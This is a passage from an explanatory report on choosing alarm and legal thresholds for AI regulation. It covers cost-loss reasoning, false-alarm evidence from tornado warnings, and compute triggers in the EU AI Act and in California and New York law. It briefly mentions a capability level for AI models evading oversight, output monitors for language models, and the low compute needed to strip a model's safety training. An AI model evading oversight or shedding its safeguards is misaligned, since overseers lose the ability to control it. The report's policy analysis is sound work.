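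The regulator's team may not be able to investigate every alarm. If it can investigate only ten of the 14 and picks them at random, it leaves about 1.3 dangerous models uninvestigated, on top of the 0.5 that the test missed. The share of dangerous models missed rises from one in ten to more than one in three. Starting with the highest scores would reduce that share, but once a team is at capacity, lowering the alarm threshold can make people less safe.

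Base rates also affect the alarm at 55. The 5 percent in the previous section was the chance that a dangerous model would score too low to trigger the alarm, but the cost-loss rule uses the chance that a model with a given score is dangerous. The two are equal only if every level of ability was equally likely before the test. If earlier models suggest that average scores cluster around 50 with a standard deviation of 8, a score of 55 is more likely to come from an ordinary model with a lucky result, and the alarm for a ratio of 5 percent rises to about 58. A regulator should make this adjustment cautiously, because a new model may have little in common with earlier ones.

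### The curve of detections against false alarms

Signal detection theory finds the best threshold from the base rates and how bad each kind of error is. For every possible threshold, analysts plot the share of dangerous cases it detects against the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, which produces the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold means moving along the curve towards more detections and more false positives, and a better test gives a higher curve.

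The economist Kim Kaivanto applies the theory to AI regulation. According to Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is the point where the slope of the curve is

slope = (share harmless / share dangerous) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed danger)

The slope is the gain in detections for each additional point of false positives. While the slope is greater than the right-hand side, lowering the threshold further is worth the extra false alarms. Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one in the same situation.

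This is the cost-loss rule in another form. A false alarm costs C more than doing nothing would have, and a missed danger costs L − C more than acting would have. In the case of 100 checks with a ratio of 5 percent, the slope should be (95 / 5) × (5 / 95), which is exactly 1. If the scores of dangerous and harmless models both follow bell curves with the same spread, as Kaivanto assumes for simplicity, the test already operates at that point, and other ratios lead to other points on the same curve:

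| C / L | Best slope | Dangerous models detected | Harmless models flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4.75 | 75 percent | 3 percent | 57 percent |
| 5 percent | 1 | 90 percent | 10 percent | 32 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.19 | 97 percent | 26 percent | 16 percent |

If a response costs $1 million and a missed danger costs $20 million, never acting on any of the 100 models would cost $100 million, and so would always acting. Following the test costs $24 million, and a perfect test would cost $5 million. The test therefore saves $76 million of a possible $95 million, or 80 percent, which equals its detection rate minus its false positive rate. According to a guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a forecast is most valuable when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, as it does here. When the two are far apart, either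 always acting or never acting is already close to the best policy, so testing adds less.

Detecting the last few dangers can be very expensive. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two public programs that look for fire and smoke in camera images. He used 4,306 images, three ways of turning the output into a single score, and 200 random splits of the images into one half for setting the threshold and another for checking it. These were the false alarm rates:

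| Fires and smoke the system may miss | Harmless images that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.5 to 1.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.2 to 3.0 percent |
| 1 percent | 6.7 to 21.9 percent |

Lowering the permitted miss rate from 10 to 5 percent roughly doubled the false alarms. Lowering it from 5 to 1 percent multiplied them by about 4 to 12, depending on the program and the scoring method, because a few fires were so small or faint that the programs gave them a score of zero, which no useful threshold can catch. An AI test that leaves out a dangerous skill has the same problem, and lowering its alarm threshold would only flag more harmless models.

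An overall target can also hide a weakness where early warning matters most. At the 5 percent target, one version of the alarm caught nearly all images with both fire and smoke, but only about 92 percent of those with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. Sandireddy could set these thresholds because he had a set of labelled images of real fires. AI regulators have no comparable set of models known to be dangerous, so they cannot yet plot the full curve of false alarms against missed dangers for their tests.

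A better signal improves an alarm more than a better threshold does. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that raises an alarm when a language model's output seems to be going wrong, and set its threshold to cap the false alarm rate. With the cap at about 30 percent, the monitor caught more than 90 percent of a small language model's wrong solutions when its signal came from a separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning. It caught about half when the signal was the language model's own confidence, which takes almost no computation to measure.

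Sandireddy fixes the rate of missed dangers, and Schirmer and colleagues fix the rate of false alarms. Either is a sensible shortcut when people can't agree on how bad each kind of error is, but choosing a rate still implies a judgment about that. A regulator that insists on missing no more than 1 percent of dangers has accepted however many false alarms result, and should at least find out how many that is.

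### Whether people stop believing alarms

People may ignore warnings, so Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* extends the cost-loss model with a compliance rate q, the probability that somebody acts when warned. The expected cost of issuing a warning becomes q × C + (1 − q) × p × L. Subtracting the cost of staying silent, p × L, leaves q × (C − p × L), which is negative for any q above zero whenever p is above C / L. So a fixed compliance rate below 1 makes warnings less useful but doesn't change the best threshold. The threshold should rise only if false alarms reduce q.

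About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good place to look for this effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings, holding other factors constant. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Simmons and Sutter estimate that the national decline in false alarms over the period reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

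The study measured casualties, not what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning in their area. In counties with a higher share of false alarms, people were less likely to shelter or take any other protective action. Yet they had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65 percent rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. These ratings also did not predict what people did. False alarms seem unlikely to change behaviour if people don't notice them, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. The researchers urge significant caution.

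*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. The study surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched their answers to official records. Neither the share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. But the average share of false alarms in these counties was almost 90 percent, and for about 30 percent of respondents it was 100 percent. If people lose faith in warnings at a much lower level, comparing counties at 80 percent with counties at 100 percent would not reveal it.

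The evidence therefore supports the claim that people respond somewhat less to warnings after false alarms, though the size of the effect is uncertain. It does not support the common belief that a system with many false alarms soon becomes useless. The value of a warning may depend heavily on how much response is lost, and *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes an explicit penalty for declining trust after repeated false alarms.

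Raising the threshold also has drawbacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters adopted a higher threshold for warnings while their skill stayed the same. They gave fewer false alarms, but they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his paper with Sutter found that false alarms and warning time had about equal effects on casualties. It concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse.

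AI alarms differ from tornado warnings because they go to a small number of developers and officials, whom the law can require to respond. That requirement should keep them from ignoring an alarm altogether, but they could still investigate carelessly after ten false ones. They also learn the result of each investigation, whereas nobody tells the public that a tornado warning was false. Developers and officials may therefore lose trust in alarms faster than the public does.

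### Very large and irreversible losses

The cost-loss rule seems to support extreme caution about catastrophes. As L grows, C / L approaches zero, so a large enough loss justifies acting on even a tiny probability. In the invented example, a ratio of 1 in 1,000 would set the alarm at a score of about 50, and a ratio of 1 in a million would set it at 43. If the analysts also counted their doubt about the risk model (a standard deviation of about 12 points in the previous section), the same 1-in-a-million ratio would set the alarm at about 1, and almost every AI model would trigger it.

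This is one version of the precautionary principle, for which Kaivanto counts more than 20 definitions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The most extreme form bans any risky activity until science shows that the damage will not happen. No test can show that, so this form prohibits every activity it applies to.

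Kaivanto shows that the weak form follows from signal detection theory when missed dangers do far more harm than false alarms. The best threshold is then so low that practically any test result would trigger action, which makes waiting for one pointless. The case of 100 checks roughly illustrates this. A model that passes the test still has a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous, and one that fails has a 32 percent chance. The regulator should therefore act even on models that pass if C / L is below 0.6 percent, and should not act even on models that fail if it is above 32 percent. The test result affects the decision only between these values, where Kaivanto's policy is to wait and monitor.

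The middle range shrinks as the test gets worse. If the test detected 60 percent of dangerous models and flagged 40 percent of harmless ones, the result would matter only for ratios between 3.4 and 7.3 percent. Two officials who put the ratio at 3 and 8 percent would then disagree, and no test result could change either one's mind. Kaivanto expects the same polarisation when the public stops trusting science to distinguish dangerous technologies from safe ones. Some people will want to shut AI development down, and others will want to remove every restriction.

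This analysis works only if the harms from false alarms and missed dangers are both finite. If somebody regards extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any precaution, and the quality of the evidence no longer matters. Opponents of precaution can likewise treat lost innovation as infinitely bad. Kaivanto cites a 2019 publication from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, which argues that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. If that means no possible harm can outweigh lost innovation, no threshold can satisfy both sides.

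Precautions can also cause harm. When governments phased out the CFC gases that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers used substitutes. Some proved toxic in animal tests, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The substitutes may also have worsened global warming. Kaivanto counts such risks among the downsides of intervening.

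They also put a floor under the threshold. Suppose that holding back a model has a probability k of causing a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent, perhaps because defenders go without a tool they needed. Acting then costs C + k × L, and the rule becomes

act when p > C / L + k

As L grows, the threshold approaches k instead of zero. If k is 1 in 1,000, a danger with a probability of 1 in a million doesn't justify holding the model back, however terrible it is. This floor applies only if the precaution could cause a loss of the same size. Delaying most models would sacrifice money and convenience, which isn't comparable to a catastrophe, so the precautionary argument still largely holds.

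Irreversibility further strengthens the case for a low threshold. A developer can release a delayed model next month but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting preserves the chance to decide later with better evidence, and Kaivanto counts the loss of that chance as part of the harm from a missed danger. This is a good argument for a low threshold when the response is a short delay or another test, but a much weaker one when the response is a permanent ban, which would also give up the chance to learn.

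### Making the first response cheap

A regulator can afford a low alarm if the first response to it is cheap. Suppose that full safeguards cost $4 million and a missed danger costs $20 million. The best single threshold detects 75 percent of dangerous models and flags 3 percent of harmless ones. Now suppose a more thorough test is available for $200,000, which detects 95 percent of dangerous models and flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The regulator could lower the first alarm and require full safeguards only if the thorough test confirms it:

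| Arrangement for 100 checks | Models that get full safeguards | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High alarm, then full safeguards | 6.6 | 1.25 | $51 million |
| Low alarm, then full safeguards | 30 | 0.15 | $121 million |
| Low alarm, then thorough test | 5.8 | 0.4 | $37 million |

In this hypothetical example, the low alarm detects 97 percent of dangerous models and flags 26 percent of harmless ones. Adding the thorough test leads to fewer missed dangers and a lower total cost than the high alarm, although every model must ultimately meet the same safety standard.

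The result depends on the two tests making independent mistakes. If both use the same poor tools to draw out a model's abilities, the second, more thorough test will wrongly clear many of the dangerous models that the first one caught. The second test also takes time, so the margin of safety has to cover that delay. If the test takes a month and capability grows by 1 point a month, the threshold for the first alarm should be 1 point lower.

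Simply delaying an alarm can help if the signal is unstable. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues found that delaying an alarm lowered total costs in their business data, compared with raising it as soon as the probability crossed the threshold. The same reasoning supports repeating a borderline AI test, provided that the model isn't already in use.

Google's framework has such a ladder. When Google changes a model, it may start with light versions of its danger tests. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely, with outside experts if needed. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, which carry lighter duties than the critical levels. One covers evading oversight, and another covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

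Before Google releases a model that has reached a tracked level, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and an internal body must approve the result. At a critical level, it must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google recommends a specific standard of protection against theft for each critical level, but not for the tracked levels.

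Under the cost-loss rule, the duties at a tracked level should be lighter because the potential loss, L, is smaller. With a fixed cost of acting, a smaller L would call for a higher threshold, so acting at a lower capability makes sense only if the response also has a lower cost. Google says its safeguards should be proportionate to the risk but gives no figures for costs or losses, so outsiders cannot check whether they are. Google also has no tracked level for cyberattacks, although its models have already reached the cyber alert threshold. The company can respond to that alert in stages, but its framework sets no duties between the alert and the critical level.

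Regulators could also grade their responses to harm that has already happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting AI incidents into "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed. A few events, including the theft of a model's weights and help with weapons of mass destruction, lead to escalation even before anyone has proved harm. Small incidents with a common cause count together, so they can trigger a response even if none of them would alone.

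The team tried the scheme on ten cases. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. It immediately escalated an AI-assisted espionage campaign. It issued only an alert for a security hole that exposed the database of a platform for AI agents, because the hole had done little harm so far but revealed a weakness that others might share. The team designed the exercise to find missed dangers and did not include a large sample of trivial incidents, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often the scheme would escalate unnecessarily.

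Continuous harms are difficult for any alarm to handle. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Counting this as an incident would keep the alarm on all the time, so it would provide no new information, but not counting it would mean the harm never triggers a response.

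Their solution comes from banking, where firms expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI alarm would similarly go off when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changed abnormally. That would make the alarm informative again, but it would treat the existing level of harm as normal. Before setting such an alarm, a regulator would have to decide whether 500,000 people a week is tolerable.

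## Choosing where legal duties begin

A regulatory threshold is harder to correct than a developer's own alarm or a test score, because it binds every developer above it and stays in place until someone amends the law. A developer can adjust an alarm that is too sensitive, and a tester can repeat a test if the score seems doubtful, but lawmakers have to choose a value that will suit models nobody has built yet.

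A legal threshold also has to use a quantity that both sides can establish when a court decides whether a company broke the law. This is probably why lawmakers keep using training compute. An alarm can use a noisy score, since an error usually leads to some extra testing.

A legal trigger also partly decides which models exist, because some developers will choose to stay just below it.

### The triggers in the EU and the United States

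The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. The European Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

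The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the developer must then also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattack, and track and report serious incidents. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the 10^25 figure, which still appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the provision as it stood that day.

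Crossing the compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, because the legal test is what the model can do. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this can happen before training ends. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities.

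The Act can also cover dangerous models that use less compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

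California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report with each new one. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, has the heavier duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally used spending on compute to identify large developers, but amendments in 2026 replaced this with California's revenue threshold. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

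| Trigger | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, more than 10^23 operations | Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU, more than 10^25 operations | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk | The duties above, plus risk assessment, evaluations, cybersecurity and incident reports |
| California, more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Transparency reports and incident reports |
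| California, the same plus $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | The duties above, plus a binding safety framework |
| New York, from 2027, 10^26 operations plus $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | A safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

The states' threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in the revoked Executive Order 14110. The two states did not adopt the order's second threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data.

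None of these values is based on a tolerable level of risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says 10^25 was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time, which a handful of companies then made. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, says thresholds should strongly predict systemic risk but does not specify a level of risk. California's SB 53 comes closest to the kind of goal a limit needs, because it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But it covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident without specifying a probability, and no published calculation connects that definition to 10^26 operations.

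### How many models each line captures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Stack reported in July 2025 that Epoch had found at least 201 models that met the lower European threshold and another 126 that might.

These are estimates, because many developers don't disclose their compute. Where it can, Epoch estimates compute from a model's size and training data, or from the hardware used. Otherwise it infers compute from benchmark scores or, for image and video models, which have no standard benchmarks, from users' preferences and the developer's resources. An outsider can therefore say with some confidence that a model is far above a threshold, but not that it is just above one.

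Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They estimate how much computing will be available for AI and then divide the part used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Epoch has made a similar projection for 10^26 operations:

| Line | Counted or estimated | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | 201 to 327 in mid-2025 | |
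| 10^25 operations | 33 disclosed models | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 operations | A few in 2025 | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, over 200 by 2030 |

The ranges for 2028 are 90 percent intervals. The middle estimates are probably too low, because the database behind them covers only notable models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold within months.

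The forecast also shows that a regulator gains little by raising the threshold. At either end of the 2028 ranges, moving from 10^25 to 10^26 operations only roughly halves the number of models covered. This reduction would be temporary, since the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. Epoch AI expects that even 10^26 could become hard to use as a regulatory threshold after a few years.

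### What a low trigger costs

Published estimates of the cost of compliance vary with who produces them. The best-known estimate covers a different part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, put that cost at €31 billion over five years. The centre belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives money from technology companies. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, replied that Mueller had misused figures from a study they had helped write for the European Commission, partly by assuming that companies would start with none of the required practices in place. The researchers also had an interest, since they were defending their own work for the Commission, which drafted the Act.

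That dispute matters for general-purpose models mainly because of the assumption about what developers already do. A legal requirement to evaluate models and secure their weights adds little cost for a developer that already does both, while a developer that does neither, likely a smaller company, has to pay the full cost.

The burden also shifts towards smaller companies as training gets cheaper. When the Commission published its explanation in 2024, training a model at the 10^25 line cost tens of millions of euros. Suppose, using invented figures, that training cost €40 million and the duties €2 million, or 5 percent as much. If the same number of operations later cost €10 million, the same duties would come to 20 percent, and the same line would apply to companies with a quarter of the budget. France and Germany had this sort of burden in mind when, according to Bertuzzi (2025), they pressed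 for a higher line to help local firms.

Legal duties also create work for regulators, who have to read what developers send in. If checking one model's documents took one official a year, the EU would need 33 officials for the models Epoch has counted and between 103 and 306 for those forecast by the end of 2028. The one-year figure is invented, but the number of officials needed would grow by the same proportion with any other figure.

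Early signs suggest that even simple duties create a lot of work. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks. Their duty under the general-purpose rules was to publish a document, and checking whether they had done so takes far less expertise than judging the quality of a risk assessment.

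Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three organisations that campaign for stronger AI safety rules, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the ones about compute. Their warning is also a reason not to set the threshold low. If officials cannot check the declarations they already receive, receiving more will add paperwork but little safety.

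### Stopping short of the line

French labour law provides the best-measured case of companies avoiding a threshold. Between 1995 and 2007, a French firm with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined records from those years and found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50.

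They estimated from this pattern that firms found the duties as costly as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the wider loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, assuming that French wages can't fall much to absorb the cost, or 1.3 percent if wages are fully flexible. Workers lost the most. Small firms gained because the duties handicapped their larger rivals and held wages down.

Misreporting may explain part of the cluster. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues argued in a 2022 note for the Institut des politiques publiques in Paris that many firms reporting 49 employees actually had more. Misreporting wastes less than turning away useful workers, but it lets firms avoid a law that was written for them. The EU faces the same problem because it relies on developers to report their own compute.

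An AI developer near the threshold can stay below it more easily than a French firm could, since the firm had to do without its fiftieth worker. A developer that planned to use 1.25 × 10^25 operations can cut the training run by a fifth and escape the EU's presumption. The model will lose little ability, because noticeable gains usually take several times more compute. The developer could then recover the loss with better data or by letting the finished model work longer on each question.

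A company competing to have the best model in the world will not train with a tenth of its rivals' compute to avoid some risk assessments. Avoidance is therefore mostly a problem among second-tier firms, and it becomes a safety problem when their models are capable enough to be dangerous.

### What a high trigger misses

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called DeepSeek-V3, which by its own tests performed about as well as the leading American models. Analysts usually estimate the compute for training a language model with

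operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the text is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU line and a thirtieth of the American one. Either trigger would have missed a model close to the best of its day.

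Silicon Valley Bank failed after Congress raised the size at which American banks face stricter supervision. Congress had set the threshold at $50 billion in assets after the financial crisis. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could keep some rules for banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. On 9 March 2023 its depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day.

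Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, partly blamed the change. His *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) estimated that the earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more assets it could sell quickly, and that it would have been about 9 percent short of the requirement in December 2022. The shortfall would have forced it to act earlier. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, disputed that Silicon Valley Bank would have fallen short and blamed the bank's managers and its supervisors.

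Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Barr favoured stricter rules and the institute's members would have had to follow them. But two facts suggest that the threshold was only part of the problem. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, so they knew of many weaknesses and had acted too slowly. And a lower threshold would have subjected the bank to the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test, but that test assumed low interest rates and the bank lost money because rates rose.

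Lowering an AI trigger from 10^26 to 10^25 operations subjects more models to legal duties, but this prevents harm only if those duties would reveal what is dangerous about the models and someone acts on the findings.

### The case against compute thresholds

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is the fullest case a developer has made against relying on compute. Cohere is a Canadian company that trains language models for businesses, so it would have to comply with rules based on compute, and it cites its own smaller models as part of its evidence.

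It argues first that compute is a weak guide to capability. Cleaner data, better training after the main run and new designs can all improve a model without a matching rise in compute. One of its examples is Meta's Llama-3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

This example is weakened by comparing the models' size rather than their compute. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above, Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Both were also well below 10^25 operations, so the comparison doesn't show that the EU threshold separates models badly. DeepSeek-V3 would have been better evidence, but it did not yet exist.

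Second, Cohere argues that capability is a weak guide to risk. It compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, when a refrigerator and a dangling live wire may carry the same wattage. A model that searches a historical archive carries very different risks from a similar one that summarises patients' notes. This is a good objection to using compute for harms that depend on where people use a model, such as biased or mistaken medical advice, and the EU has separate rules for high-risk uses. The objection is weaker for help with weapons or cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a general-purpose model for either, even if it was meant for something harmless.

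The third argument is about how to count compute. When a system combines several models, adding up all their compute may overstate its risk, while counting each model separately may understate it. Later developers may also train an open model further on scattered hardware that no single party can measure. Multilingual models need more compute for each language they cover, so a single threshold may burden them more even if they are no more dangerous. Cohere considers these problems solvable with clearer standards.

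Cohere also expects companies to find ways around the threshold. Under the American executive order, for instance, a developer could have kept the share of biological data in its training low enough to avoid the stricter 10^23 threshold. Finally, Cohere fears that safety teams will spend their time on hypothetical dangers from large models and neglect present ones such as bias and misinformation.

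In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and her co-authors accept much of the criticism of compute thresholds. They argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter, and that capability tests should determine whether a developer needs more safeguards. Cohere itself concedes that compute thresholds have some merit and asks for other measures to complement them, so the two positions are closer than the titles suggest.

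The reply works only if the law uses compute as a filter to select models for further scrutiny. California's duties fit that description fairly well, since they consist mostly of publishing and reporting. The EU's duties fit it only in part. They include evaluating the model, which is further scrutiny, but the developer must also pay for stronger cybersecurity before anyone has found a dangerous capability. The reply also doesn't help with models below the threshold, since the later tests that can correct false alarms aren't run on them.

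A threshold used as a filter should therefore be low, and the duties it triggers should cost little to meet. Current law partly reverses this. The EU attaches expensive duties to 10^25 operations, while the American states attach cheaper ones to 10^26. California could probably lower its compute threshold without imposing much cost, especially since its revenue condition already exempts small companies from the heaviest duties.

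### Designs that soften the choice

A law could work in two stages, like a low alarm followed by a thorough test. Every developer above a low compute threshold would run standard tests, and only those whose models showed a dangerous capability would need safeguards. The second stage needs a measurement that will stand up in court, and a developer that runs its own tests can do them half-heartedly. The regulator therefore needs the power to repeat the tests, which the Commission now has. In its first requests for information, it asked about independent outside evaluations.

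The EU and California both add duties in steps, with more starting at a second line. Steps weaken a developer's incentive to stay just below a line. If all the duties cost €2 million a year and start at one line, a developer just below it saves €2 million a year by staying there. If half of them start at a lower line, the developer saves only €1 million by staying just below either line instead of crossing it. But the duties at a step can be too light. Barr made this complaint about the lighter rules that the Federal Reserve had kept for banks above $100 billion, which applied to Silicon Valley Bank.

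According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that alters somebody else's model becomes responsible as a developer under EU rules only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This spares thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own products. However, the rule does not cover one of the most dangerous changes, removing a model's safety training, because that takes a tiny fraction of the original compute.

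**Revenue conditions.** California's $500 million condition keeps the heaviest duties away from start-ups and universities, and revenue is easier to verify than compute. The condition is also harder to avoid, since few companies would turn down sales to escape a safety framework. But revenue has little to do with danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products yet could train the world's most capable model and have only the lighter duties. The condition also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can be large for months before the heaviest duties apply. Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank lagged in a similar way when the bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021.

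Revenue conditions work best for duties that are expensive but not urgent. They are a poor way to decide who must report dangerous incidents, which is presumably why California requires every frontier developer to report them.

A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, which holds most of the evidence. The developer of a large but harmless model, such as one that only forecasts weather, can in principle still avoid the duties. The EU's version is narrow because it allows rebuttal only in exceptional cases. Considering how far the model exceeds the threshold also repeats the weakness of the original measure.

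Designation is meant to correct the opposite error, missing a dangerous model. The presumption applies automatically, but to designate a smaller model, the Commission first has to notice it and gather evidence about its capabilities. The scientific panel that can send alerts has existed only since June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in November the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects on evaluations and on dangers such as cyberattacks. Missed dangers are therefore likely to last longer than false alarms, although a developer also has to wait at least six months to challenge a designation, which is a long time in the life of a model.

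**Relative thresholds.** Cohere suggests regulating the models with the top scores on regularly updated benchmarks, so that the threshold rises as models improve. Kumar and Manning tried something similar with compute. A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But a developer could not tell whether it had to comply without knowing what its rivals had trained. A relative threshold also isn't based on how much risk is tolerable. If a certain amount of compute is enough to build a model that can help with a devastating attack, it is still enough after someone trains a bigger one.

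### Working back from the alarm

A regulator can keep the connection to risk by starting from the alarm threshold. Let C be the smallest amount of compute with which a developer could currently build a model that reaches the alarm. Better algorithms reduce this amount by some factor a each year, and the law may go unamended for Y years. A trigger that still catches such a model at the end of that time is

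trigger = C / a^Y

Suppose that C is 5 × 10^25 operations, that the compute needed falls threefold each year, and that lawmakers need two years to amend the trigger. The trigger should then be 5 × 10^25 divided by 9, or about 5.6 × 10^24 operations. These inputs are invented, and the real C is hard to estimate because it depends on the most efficient developer, not the average one. But experts can debate each input, which they can't do when a trigger is chosen because a few companies happened to be above it.

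The regulator can then check whether it could handle the number of models covered. In the forecast for 2028, each tenfold change in the threshold changes that number by a factor of about 2.2. If the same pattern holds a little below 10^25, lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^24 would add only about a fifth more models. If that is too many, it is usually better to reduce what the law requires of developers near the threshold than to raise the threshold, which would exempt the efficient developers whose models the calculation was meant to catch.

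## Checking a threshold against its record and moving it

The hypothetical alarm at a score of 55 depends on guesses about how much ability testers miss, how fast models improve and what a response costs. Once the alarm is in use, a regulator can start replacing those guesses with records. If the alarm goes off for twenty models and all of them turn out to be harmless, developers will ask for a higher threshold. Those twenty false alarms are much weaker evidence for raising it than one might expect.

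### What to record at each alarm

Each entry should contain the reading, its distance from the limit, the developer's response, and what people later learned about the model.

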